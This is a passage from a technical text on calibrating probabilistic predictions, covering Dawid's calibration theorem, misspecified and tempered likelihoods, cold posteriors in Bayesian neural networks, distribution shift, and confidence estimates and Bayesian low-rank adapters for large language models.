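Dawid proved a strong result for the case with feedback. Each day a forecaster who knows everything that has happened so far gives a probability for an event on the next day. A tester chooses which days to count, using any rule that depends only on information available before the outcome. The tester then compares the average forecast on the chosen days with the share of those days on which the event happened. If the tester chooses infinitely many days, the difference shrinks to zero with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution.

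The proof takes the outcome minus the forecast on the n-th chosen day and divides this difference by n. Given the past, the resulting term has an expected value of zero and a variance of at most 1/(4n²). The variance of the running total therefore never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41, so the total converges to a finite value by the martingale convergence theorem. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the plain average of the differences goes to zero.

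If the tester selects the days with a forecast near 30%, the theorem gives ordinary calibration. It also applies to credible intervals and to other selections, such as only the days after rain.

Dawid thought this result was bad news for the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and 80 of the first 100 temperatures turn out higher. A coherent forecaster treated each of those days as a fair coin toss, independent of the earlier ones, so by the forecaster's own probabilities the chance of 80 or more was about 6 in ten billion. The forecaster must still give a probability of one half to the next temperature exceeding its median, and correcting the forecasts for past miscalibration would be incoherent. Yet no realistic forecaster is certain of being calibrated, and Dawid was reluctant to give up "Cromwell's rule", which forbids assigning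 zero probability to something that could happen.

In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane wrote that coherence is a very mild requirement. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent, but will soon be wrong. Kadane also doubted that anyone could specify the full distribution in the theorem, since they would have to state in advance how to react to every future discovery.

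Dawid had left open whether some prior might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none is. For any prior, one can construct a world that responds to its forecasts. After a forecast x of up to 50%, the event happens with probability x + 50%, and after a higher forecast it happens with probability 1 − x. If the event is rain, it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 20% of the days with an 80% forecast. No forecast matches its own frequency, but the forecaster remains certain of long-run calibration. Real weather does not react to forecasts like this, so the example is no reason to expect bad calibration in practice. But it shows that coherence alone cannot guarantee good calibration, and that any guarantee needs an assumption about the world.

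The paradox is fairly harmless for machine learning, as Dawid pointed out, because people use a statistical system tentatively and change or discard it when its predictions conflict with the outcomes. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, Dawid (2004) later developed this attitude into a general method for falsifying probabilistic theories.

Choosing which test cases to count also helps testers detect dependence between errors. Suppose the detector gives wrong answers on 10% of video frames overall, but on 50% of the frames that directly follow a wrong answer. A model that assumes independent errors will converge on a forecast of 10%, which passes the ordinary calibration test. That forecast fails badly if the tester counts only frames that follow an error. Dawid recommends this kind of selection because the ordinary test has almost no power to detect such dependence.

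### When the assumed model is wrong

If the model includes the true process and the prior does not exclude it, the forecasts become calibrated as data accumulate, under weak conditions that Dawid describes. But if the model is misspecified, none of its settings matches the true process, and more data make the posterior more certain of the least bad one.

Suppose the detector estimates distances with a standard error of 1 metre for nearby people and 3 metres for distant ones, and half of the people are in each group. A model that assumes equal noise everywhere will estimate a standard error of about 2.2 metres. Its 90% ranges then contain the true distance almost 100% of the time for nearby people but only 78% of the time for distant ones. Overall coverage is 89%. Collecting more measurements would not change these numbers.

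The same wrong assumption can do more damage, as Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in a well-known 2017 example. Half of their data points lie exactly at zero, and the rest scatter around a flat line. The model includes curves of increasing complexity, among them the correct flat line, but it assumes equal noise at every point. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to more and more complex curves that predicted badly. An average of many wiggly curves can fit such data better than any one curve with constant noise, because the curves agree at the noise-free points, where the averaged prediction is narrow, and disagree elsewhere, where it is wide. The posterior gives these curves high weight because they fit well together, even though each one is poor.

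Their remedy is to reduce the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

p_η(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ)^η × p(θ)

Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by checking how well parameter values drawn from the posterior predict the next observation.

A simpler case shows what this *tempered likelihood* does. Suppose the developers test the detector on 1,000 frames, with ten nearly identical frames from each of 100 scenes. The detector is wrong on all ten frames of eight scenes, which makes 80 errors. If the developers assume independent frames and a uniform prior, they get a Beta(81, 921) posterior with a 95% interval of about 6.5% to 9.8%. With η = 0.1, the 80 errors count as 8 and the 920 right answers as 92. The posterior is then Beta(9, 93), with an interval of about 4% to 15%. This is the correct posterior for 100 independent scenes with eight errors.

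The developers could have avoided tempering here by counting scenes instead of frames. Tempering would not help with the distance estimates, because the model would still converge on 2.2 metres for everyone. When developers can find out what is wrong with a likelihood, correcting it is better than tempering.

### When the computation is wrong

Even with correct assumptions, a poor approximation to the posterior can give miscalibrated predictions. *Simulation-based calibration*, which Sean Talts and colleagues described in 2018, tests the computation in an artificial world where the assumptions are true by construction:

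1. Draw parameter values from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the likelihood with those values.
3. Run the approximate method on this dataset and draw, say, 99 samples from its posterior.
4. Choose a quantity of interest and count how many of the 99 samples fall below its true value.
5. Repeat several hundred times and plot a histogram of the counts.

Given the simulated data, the true value is a random draw from the exact posterior. If the 99 samples also come from the exact posterior, the true value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. Counts that pile up at both ends show that the approximate posterior is too narrow, counts that pile up in the middle show that it is too wide, and a slope indicates bias.

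The same approximation can give intervals that are far too narrow for one prediction and too wide for another. The previous section's toy detector, which adds up a weight for a visible head and a weight for visible legs, is an example. The variational approximation with independent weights gave the half-hidden person's score a spread of 0.10 instead of 0.71, so its 95% intervals would contain the true value in only 22% of simulations. For the person in full view, it gave a spread of 0.14 instead of 0.10, so the intervals would contain the true value in 99.4% of simulations. A reviewer should therefore ask for the calibration check on the predictions that affect decisions.

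The method does not test whether the prior and likelihood describe real roads. It also requires hundreds of training runs, so it is practical only for small networks or methods that fit quickly.

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) ran a related check on networks with one to three layers of ten units each. They simulated data from the prior and compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a fast sampler that normally uses small batches of data. The two agreed closely, and both gave the best predictions when they sampled from the ordinary Bayesian posterior. On real data, the ordinary posterior did not give the best predictions.

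### Cold posteriors

To study this, Wenzel and colleagues raised the whole posterior to a power that depends on a temperature T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is Bayes' rule. A *cold posterior* has T below 1 and is more concentrated, as if the data had arrived several times. At T = 0.1 and with a uniform prior, the posterior from 100 independent images, Beta(9, 93), becomes Beta(81, 921), the same overconfident result as in the example with repeated frames. (This T controls how widely the weights vary and is not the temperature used in temperature scaling.)

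The main experiments used a 20-layer image classifier on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on film reviews. At temperature T = 1, the averaged prediction was worse than the prediction of a single network trained in the ordinary way. The image classifier's accuracy and log score were much better at temperatures between 0.0001 and 0.1. Lowering the temperature also improved its Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE). The text classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. Many earlier papers with good results had also used cold posteriors (T < 1), in one case because of a programming mistake.

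If the prior, likelihood and computation were all correct, T = 1 would give the best expected log score. The *cold posterior effect* is therefore a sign that at least one of them is wrong, and researchers have disagreed about which.

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the effect. Networks drawn from their standard normal prior assigned most images to the same few classes, which a good classifier would not do. But changing the prior's width did not remove the effect, so this explanation was incomplete. They found less evidence that the sampler was the cause, since its diagnostics looked good and the best temperature was below 1 for every batch size they tried.

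Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, attributed the effect to *data augmentation*, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without it, the effect disappeared. Augmentation gives the network more information than the likelihood accounts for, so a more concentrated posterior may be reasonable. On the film reviews, which were not augmented, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and got the best accuracy and log score at T = 1, although slightly colder posteriors had a lower ECE. This does not show that the sampler caused the earlier effect, because they also used a different prior variance, 1/40 instead of Wenzel and colleagues' 1.

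Laurence Aitchison proposed that careful labelling also plays a part. Suppose a dataset includes an image only if three people independently give it the same label. If each of them chooses a particular label with probability p, all three choose it with probability p³. The usual likelihood uses p, so it undercounts the evidence in the label, and cooling the likelihood makes up for this. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) cites another explanation, which is that the ordinary posterior underfits the training data and cooling improves the fit.

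More recent evidence points to the approximation. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested several approximate methods on three image datasets, with four types of prior and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. Even without augmentation, variational methods with independent weights had a pronounced cold posterior effect. Ensembles whose members push one another apart during training had a much weaker one. The type of prior made little difference.

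Cheng and colleagues suggest an explanation based on earlier work by Odgers. Variational inference with independent weights can overestimate the spread of predictions while underestimating the spread of the weights, and cooling partly corrects this. The variational approximation for the toy detector has both errors. In the experiments, each method was tuned for accuracy with a limited budget, so the results are better evidence that the effect depends on the method than for a ranking of methods by calibration.

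The effect also occurs outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that agents learning simple video games performed better at lower temperatures across 50 random seeds.

The cold posterior effect probably has several causes, and their importance varies with the data and the method. Cheng and colleagues sensibly recommend tuning the temperature T on held-out data, but whatever the cause, the result is then an empirical correction. Developers should not present its credible intervals as those of the posterior that follows from their prior and likelihood, and they need separate test data to check its calibration.

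Another option is to train for calibration directly. In *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, Huang, Park and Simeone (2024) add a penalty for calibration error to the variational objective. They also train the network to be uncertain on unfamiliar images, but this can make it too uncertain on familiar ones. Their full method therefore rejects inputs when calibration is likely to be poor, and it achieves its best results only when it rejects enough inputs.

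### Corrupted images

Calibration is harder for all the methods so far under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was fitted or tested on and the data it meets in use. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison in 2019. Among other tests, they trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption became more severe. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but lost much of its benefit on corrupted ones, where deep ensembles generally performed best.

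Izmailov and colleagues tested whether a more accurate posterior would do better still, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialized processors. They trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images and drew 240 networks from each of three independent runs, with 70,248 gradient steps per network. This took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. The three runs agreed well in their predictions but not in all of their weights, so the result, though the best available reference, is not guaranteed to be the exact posterior.

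The table shows each method's accuracy on clean images and its average accuracy over all the corruptions that Ovadia and colleagues used.

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference, independent weights | 86.5% | 75.4% |
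| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the most accurate method on clean images, but on corrupted images it was slightly less accurate than a single network and had poor log scores. Its weakness was specific to corruption, since it was at least as good as the ensemble at recognizing images from other datasets as unfamiliar. None of these networks trained with augmentation, and an ordinary network that did, the baseline used by Wenzel and colleagues, reached 92.2% on the same clean test set. The two networks and training sets differed in other ways, but augmentation may well improve accuracy more than a nearly exact posterior does.

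*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) shows that a Bayesian average can be less accurate than a single network on corrupted images. At the most severe level of a corruption that makes images blocky, the Bayesian average had an accuracy of 44%, compared with 69% for a single network at the posterior's peak. The cause is easiest to see with handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights attached to it never affect the output in training, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks these weights to zero, but a Bayesian method samples them at random. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, each sampled network multiplies the noise by large random weights.

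Suppose the pedestrian detector's images have 100 border pixels that were black throughout training, and each of their weights has a prior standard deviation of 1. A sensor fault then gives all of these pixels a value of 0.5. In a linear model, this adds random noise to the score, with a standard deviation of 5. If the score for "person" was 4 higher than for "empty road", a single model with zero border weights stays 98% confident, while the confidence of the Bayesian average falls to about 77%. The Bayesian answer is still "person", because the noise cancels on average. In a network with hidden layers, the noise passes through nonlinear steps and distorts the features that later layers use, so averaging no longer removes it. The paper finds that this problem arises whenever the training inputs have any linear dependency, such as one pixel always equalling the sum of two others, and the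 model is nonlinear in its parameters.

This failure is consistent with the proof at the start of the section, which allows unfamiliar inputs but requires the prior to be right about every weight that those inputs make relevant. The standard prior implies that a bright corner pixel is as likely to matter as any other pixel, which is false for handwritten digits. As with the width of the toy detector's prior, no test on familiar images can detect this error.

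The paper proposes a prior that gives a low variance to first-layer weights in directions that the training data never occupy, and reports better results under shift. But such a prior can also remove a useful warning, as the toy detector shows. Head and legs always appeared together in its training images, so the difference between their weights is one of these directions. With a very low prior variance there, the spread for the half-hidden person would fall from 0.71 to about 0.05. Deciding whether variation in a new direction is harmless noise or a reason for caution requires knowledge about the road that the training images don't contain.

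Later methods have brought uneven gains. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, so that uncertainty grows far from the training data. They report much better uncertainty estimates, but because they simulate shifts by drawing small random samples from the training set, the method may fail for a shift unlike anything in that set. The method in *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) had competitive log scores on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees but did worse at larger angles, partly because some rotated digits are ambiguous.

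*Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) gives separate results for ten corruptions. One version of its method improved the log score from 2.78 to 1.33 on images reduced to their edges and from 0.31 to 0.22 on rotated images, but worsened it from 0.29 to 0.35 on foggy images. An average over the corruptions would not show the worse score in fog, which is important to anyone who wants to use the method on a vehicle.

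### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can test the parts of a Bayesian method separately. The table lists six checks and, for each, the result that should cause concern and where to look for the fault.

| Check | Worrying result | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate data from the prior and refit | The ranks of the true values are not evenly spread | Computation |
| Draw networks from the prior before training | Most images get the same class | Prior |
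| Vary T and score held-out cases | The best T is far from 1 | Prior, likelihood or computation |
| Count only the frames that follow an error | The error rate differs clearly from the forecast | Likelihood |
| Add noise to inputs that were constant in training | Accuracy falls more than for a single network | Prior on unconstrained weights |
| Corrupt images with increasing severity | Accuracy falls faster than confidence | Model and prior outside the training data |

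The developers should finalize the selection rules, corruptions and severity levels before they see any results. The corruptions should include ones that resemble what the vehicle will meet, such as rain on the lens, and not only the standard set from published benchmarks.

To justify its extra computation, the Bayesian method should pass these checks and also beat both a single network with temperature scaling and a deep ensemble that uses the same amount of computation, in the conditions where the vehicle most needs good uncertainty estimates. Suppose the developers choose the log score on 2,000 night images from separate drives as the deciding test. The Bayesian method scores 0.03 worse per image than the ensemble, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.6 across images. The deficit is then more than twice its standard error of about 0.013. That result would count against using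 the method on this vehicle, even if its posterior were very accurate. If the deficit were 0.01, the comparison would be inconclusive, and the developers would need either more night images or another reason to prefer the Bayesian method.

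## Confidence estimates for large language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities measure how likely some text is to come next, not how likely it is to be true, although they resemble the class probabilities of an image classifier.

Suppose the developers of the hypothetical pedestrian detector use a language model to read safety drivers' notes from test drives. For each note, the model must answer whether the detector missed a person. To check the language model's calibration, the developers must first decide which of its probabilities to check.

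### Tokens, answers and stated claims

Suppose that after one note the model assigns a probability of 48% to "yes", 12% to "no" and 40% to other openings such as "The". The 48% is a *token probability*, which depends on how people phrase their answers as well as on what happened. To get an *answer probability*, the developers keep only the probabilities of the permitted answers and rescale them to add up to one, which gives 80% for "yes". *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure for multiple-choice questions, as do most tests of Bayesian methods for language models.

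Token probabilities don't measure a model's confidence in a free-text claim, because one claim has many wordings. A twelve-token sentence in which every token has a probability of 90% has a total probability of only 28%, even if all the likely alternatives mean the same thing. Token probabilities can also mislead when the model reasons before answering. If it is asked whether a detector missed a cyclist and first writes "so the detector missed the cyclist", it will then give "yes" a probability near 100%, however weak the reasoning was.

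Developers can also ask the model how sure it is. The model generates this *stated confidence*, such as "90%", as text, so it may not match the token probabilities. A model can therefore be calibrated in one of these senses and badly miscalibrated in another.

### What post-training does

Developers first train a language model to predict a large body of text. This training uses the log score, a proper scoring rule, so it favours calibrated token probabilities. *Post-training* then teaches the model to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

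OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration. On a subset of MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained model gave to options A to D closely matched how often those options were correct. After post-training, the match was significantly worse.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had found the same problem in a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. It suggests that this training concentrates a model's predictions on the answers that earn the most reward. Suppose that, for some type of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and the only alternative is right 40% of the time. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions is right in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases, while a model that always gives the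 likelier answer is right in 60%. Training with a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one therefore pushes the model's probability for the likelier answer from 60% towards 100%, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

If training sharpens all the probabilities in a similar way, temperature scaling can correct much of the resulting miscalibration. In the 2022 experiment, a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on several tests.

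Later studies disagree about which stage of post-training does the most harm to calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, harmed calibration and that RLHF added little further damage. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found poor calibration in open models trained on human preferences, and improved it with temperature scaling and with further training aimed at calibration. Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration without losing accuracy, as *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) showed by using the model's own token-level confidence as the reward.

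The harm to calibration isn't inevitable and seems to depend on what the training rewards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers damage calibration mainly because they don't measure it. Most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

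In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison by training copies of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same mathematics problems in three ways: imitation of a stronger model's correct solutions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, and *distillation*, in which the stronger model's token probabilities guide the copy's own attempts. They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were.

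The table shows averages over four benchmarks. The ranking column gives the probability that confidence before the model began to reason was higher for a solved problem than for an unsolved one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The other columns compare the accuracy of a majority vote among all sampled solutions with that of a vote among the most confident tenth.

| Training | Ranking before reasoning | Vote among all | Vote among most confident |
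|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 59% | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 53% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 64% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, confidence was misleading at the start but the most useful of all at the end. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the low ranking score appeared on all four benchmarks. The experiment tested only whether confidence ranks answers in the right order, so a model could score perfectly and still state 99% confidence where 70% would be correct.

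### Measurements from 2026

Recent models still tend to be overconfident when asked how sure they are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories answered questions by searching documents and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They routinely reported 90 to 100 but were right far less often than those ratings implied. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated almost all its answers in this range, while Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its ratings somewhat more. No model declined to answer, but the test gave no credit for declining.

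GPT-5.6-sol's calibration was very different in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), where its mean confidence when judging whether portraits were real was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident on this task, by up to 29 points, while the leading models tested in July had mean confidence close to their accuracy. Calibration evidently depends on both the model and the task, so the detector's developers can infer little about calibration on drivers' notes from a good result on portraits.

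Overconfidence is not universal. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) compared the outputs of *decision models*, which return a probability for each available option instead of writing an answer, with the token probabilities of Gemma, an ordinary language model.

| System | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, token probabilities | 98% | 79% | 19.1% |
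| Torchcast-27B | 70% | 69% | 7.2% |
| Vega-27B | 51% | 78% | 26.6% |

Vega-27B was badly underconfident. Torchcast-27B's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 7.2%, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel in the average but not in ECE. The near-zero gap for GPT-5.6-sol on portraits could hide similar errors. Cygnet, whose training includes a calibration step, was the best-calibrated system, with an ECE of 2.6%.

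Correcting the average confidence does not help much if confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested how well models detect false or unsupported statements in text. The GPT-6 models were more overconfident than the decision models. Across all the judges, a correct judgment had higher confidence than an incorrect one in only 67% to 73% of comparisons. Temperature scaling cannot improve this figure for two-way judgments because it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged.

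### Bayesian low-rank adapters

Developers with access to a model's weights can try to improve its uncertainty estimates when they *fine-tune* it (train it further on a particular task). For example, the detector's developers might fine-tune it on 500 drivers' notes with correct answers. Modern language models have billions of weights, too many for most methods for approximating a posterior, so recent work restricts the posterior to a low-rank adapter (LoRA).

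An adapter leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has n rows and d columns, then B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The rank r is small, often 8. For a square W₀ with 3,584 rows and r = 8, the adapter has 8 × (3,584 + 3,584) = 57,344 weights, compared with 12.8 million in W₀.

The Bayesian version treats A, B or both as unknown, and averages the predictions over their posterior:

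p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, A, B) p(A, B | D) dA dB

This posterior contains no uncertainty about W₀. If the original model has learned something false and the 500 notes aren't relevant to it, the sampled adapters may all reproduce the mistake and agree with one another.

The main methods differ in where they put the randomness and how they choose its size. *Laplace-LoRA*, which Adam Yang and colleagues published in 2024, applies the Laplace approximation to an already trained adapter. It adds no trainable weights, but storing and using the curvature takes a lot of memory. Samplawski and colleagues could not run it for a 32-billion-weight model on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

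*BLoB*, from Yibin Wang and colleagues in the same year, uses variational inference during fine-tuning. It learns a mean and a spread for every entry of A and a single value for every entry of B:

W = W₀ + B(A_μ + A_σ ∘ ε)

Here ε is a matrix of fresh standard normal noise, and ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. For a model with seven billion weights, the spreads add about 1.6 million trainable numbers to the adapter's 3.8 million.

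*Training-free Bayesianization* (TFB) also starts from a trained adapter, but does not require curvature estimates. It adds noise whose size is set by a single scale, and searches for the largest scale at which performance on a chosen dataset stays within a fixed tolerance. The amount of uncertainty therefore depends directly on the tolerance the developers choose.

*ScalaBL*, the method that Samplawski and colleagues propose, inserts a short random vector between the two matrices:

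W = W₀ + B diag(s_μ + s_σ ∘ ε) A

The vector has only r entries, so each adapted matrix needs 2r extra numbers, or 16 at rank 8. The seven-billion-weight model needs 912 in total. On a small version of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning with two possible answers, ScalaBL reduced this model's ECE from 20.1% to 8.9%, while BLoB reached 7.9%. The model with 32 billion weights was already better calibrated after ordinary fine-tuning, with an ECE of 12.9%, and ScalaBL reduced it only to 10.9%. A plain ensemble of three adapters had the lowest ECE on four of the six tests with the larger model.

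Newer variants change the form of the randomness again. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) replaces ScalaBL's continuous vector with random zeros and ones, so each sample switches off some of the adapter's r components. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) makes the noise depend on the input x. Each entry a of the matrix A has a variance of α(x) × a², where a small network computes α(x). BaLoRA therefore uses Bayes' rule more loosely, because a posterior over fixed weights would not change from one question to the next.

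BaLoRA has mainly improved accuracy, raising a Llama model's score on one set of science questions from 71.2% to 78.6%. Coscia and colleagues report only accuracy for language tasks. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) on image classifiers, where the gains were small. On CIFAR-100, BaLoRA's ECE was 4.12%, compared with 4.25% for an ordinary adapter, and on one of the four datasets there was no gain. There is therefore little evidence so far that BaLoRA improves the calibration of language models.

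### The 84% reduction and its baseline

The largest reported improvement comes from *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The method draws a small random matrix for each of A and B, nine by nine in the main tests, and expands it into the full matrix using learned projections and some added noise. A normalizing flow, another learned transformation, lets the small matrices follow distributions more complicated than a normal distribution. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as it does for an ordinary adapter.

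They report that their method reduces ECE by up to 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The 84% reduction was on the small WinoGrande set, where ECE fell from 30.8% to 4.9%. Their results for other methods provide a further comparison. All values are ECEs in per cent for Llama-2-7B.

| Test | Ordinary adapter | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
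| WinoGrande, small | 30.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 4.9 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 24.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Bayesian-LoRA's expected calibration error (ECE) was 62% lower than temperature scaling's on the small WinoGrande set, but temperature scaling did better on the two ARC tests (school science questions). Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE on only two of the six tests.

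The log score on the small WinoGrande set is also a reason for caution. Bayesian-LoRA scored 0.79, worse than temperature scaling at 0.68 and BLoB at 0.63. A model that gave 50% to both answers on every question would score 0.69. Bayesian-LoRA therefore made some very confident mistakes despite its low ECE, which is a binned average and can hide them.

Bayesian-LoRA's results are more impressive under distribution shift. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, then tested them on MMLU questions from other fields. On law questions, Bayesian-LoRA had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 22.7% for temperature scaling and 23.9% for Laplace-LoRA. It also had the lowest ECE on computer science and health, but on engineering its ECE of 20.4% was worse than that of both other methods. Even 16.5% is still far too high to rely on the model's confidence.

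### Bayesian Adaptation Gym

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of these methods so far. It does not test Bayesian-LoRA or BaLoRA, so it cannot confirm or refute the 84% figure, but it examines the kind of test that produced that figure. It is independent of Lin and colleagues, but it comes from the group that developed ScalaBL, one of the methods it ranks.

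The benchmark uses Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights for text and 2 to 8 billion for text with images. All adapters have rank 8. Sampling methods average ten samples per prediction, and most results are means over four training runs with different random seeds. The benchmark compares Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, TFB, ScalaBL, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of ten adapters. The baselines are ordinary fine-tuning, with and without weight decay, and temperature scaling.

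The paper starts by criticizing the usual tests. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, because the model could already answer most of the questions. In such a case, a Bayesian adapter has little to learn and uses a lot of computation just to adjust confidence. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was indeed competitive with BLoB and TFB on every measure of uncertainty and at every model size.

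The benchmark therefore also includes tasks on which fine-tuning substantially improves accuracy. In one, the model must give the output of a random logic circuit, and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%. In another, the model is given the graph of a function and must choose which of four formulas produced it, and accuracy rose from 67.3% to 96.6%.

The benchmark measures the effect of training set size by fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight model on increasingly large versions of WinoGrande. With few training examples, the Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary fine-tuning, but all the methods converged to similar results as the training set grew. This is expected from Bayes' rule, since more data narrow the posterior until averaging over it makes little difference.

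In another experiment, models answered questions about medical images with added noise. Accuracy fell steeply for every method. Models with ordinary fine-tuning still assigned high confidence to wrong answers under the heaviest noise, while confidence dropped sharply in models using BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA. But temperature scaling was competitive here too, which suggests that much of the benefit came from lowering confidence in general rather than from recognizing the noise.

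The clearest advantage appeared in *active learning*, where the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. The experiment used the task with graphs and formulas and went as follows:

1. Label ten random examples.
2. Train a new adapter on all the labelled examples.
3. Score every unlabelled example by the model's uncertainty.
4. Label the ten with the highest scores, and return to the second step.

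Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a better log score than the baselines, and ScalaBL did especially well. Better choices of examples may not have been the reason. The Bayesian methods chose examples by mutual information and the baselines by entropy, so the selection rule changed along with the model. The training sets were also very small, and the WinoGrande experiment had already shown that Bayesian methods do better with small training sets even when nobody chooses the examples. Training every method on the same examples would separate these explanations.

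The extra computation comes mainly at prediction time. Ten samples require ten passes through the whole language model, and all the sampling methods were much slower than a single adapter. Peak memory was about the same, since the passes run one after another. Laplace-LoRA needs no repeated passes but was still slower than an ordinary adapter, and its memory use grew quickly with model size.

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that developers who mainly want a calibrated classifier should collect a validation set and use temperature scaling. This is sensible advice for the model that reads drivers' notes if its developers have a few thousand labelled notes. If they have only 500 and people will have to label more, BLoB, TFB or ScalaBL is worth trying. The developers should still set aside some labelled notes for temperature scaling as a comparison.

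### Confidence from the outputs alone

Many of the strongest models are available only as a service, so outside developers cannot sample their weights and may not see their token probabilities. They can still ask a model the same question many times and estimate the probability that it will give a particular answer from the share of responses that do.

For free text, somebody or something has to decide which answers agree. *Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. Suppose the developers ask ten times why the detector missed a person, and get these answers:

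| Answer | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 3 | Glare |
| Glare from the sun | 3 | Glare |
| Sun shining into the camera | 1 | Glare |
| A wet lens | 2 | Water on the lens |
| Rain on the lens | 1 | Water on the lens |

The five wordings have an entropy of 1.50 nats, but the two meanings, with shares of 70% and 30%, have an entropy of only 0.61 nats because most of the variation was in the phrasing. In practice, another language model usually groups the answers by meaning, checking whether two answers imply each other, and its mistakes change the calculated entropy.

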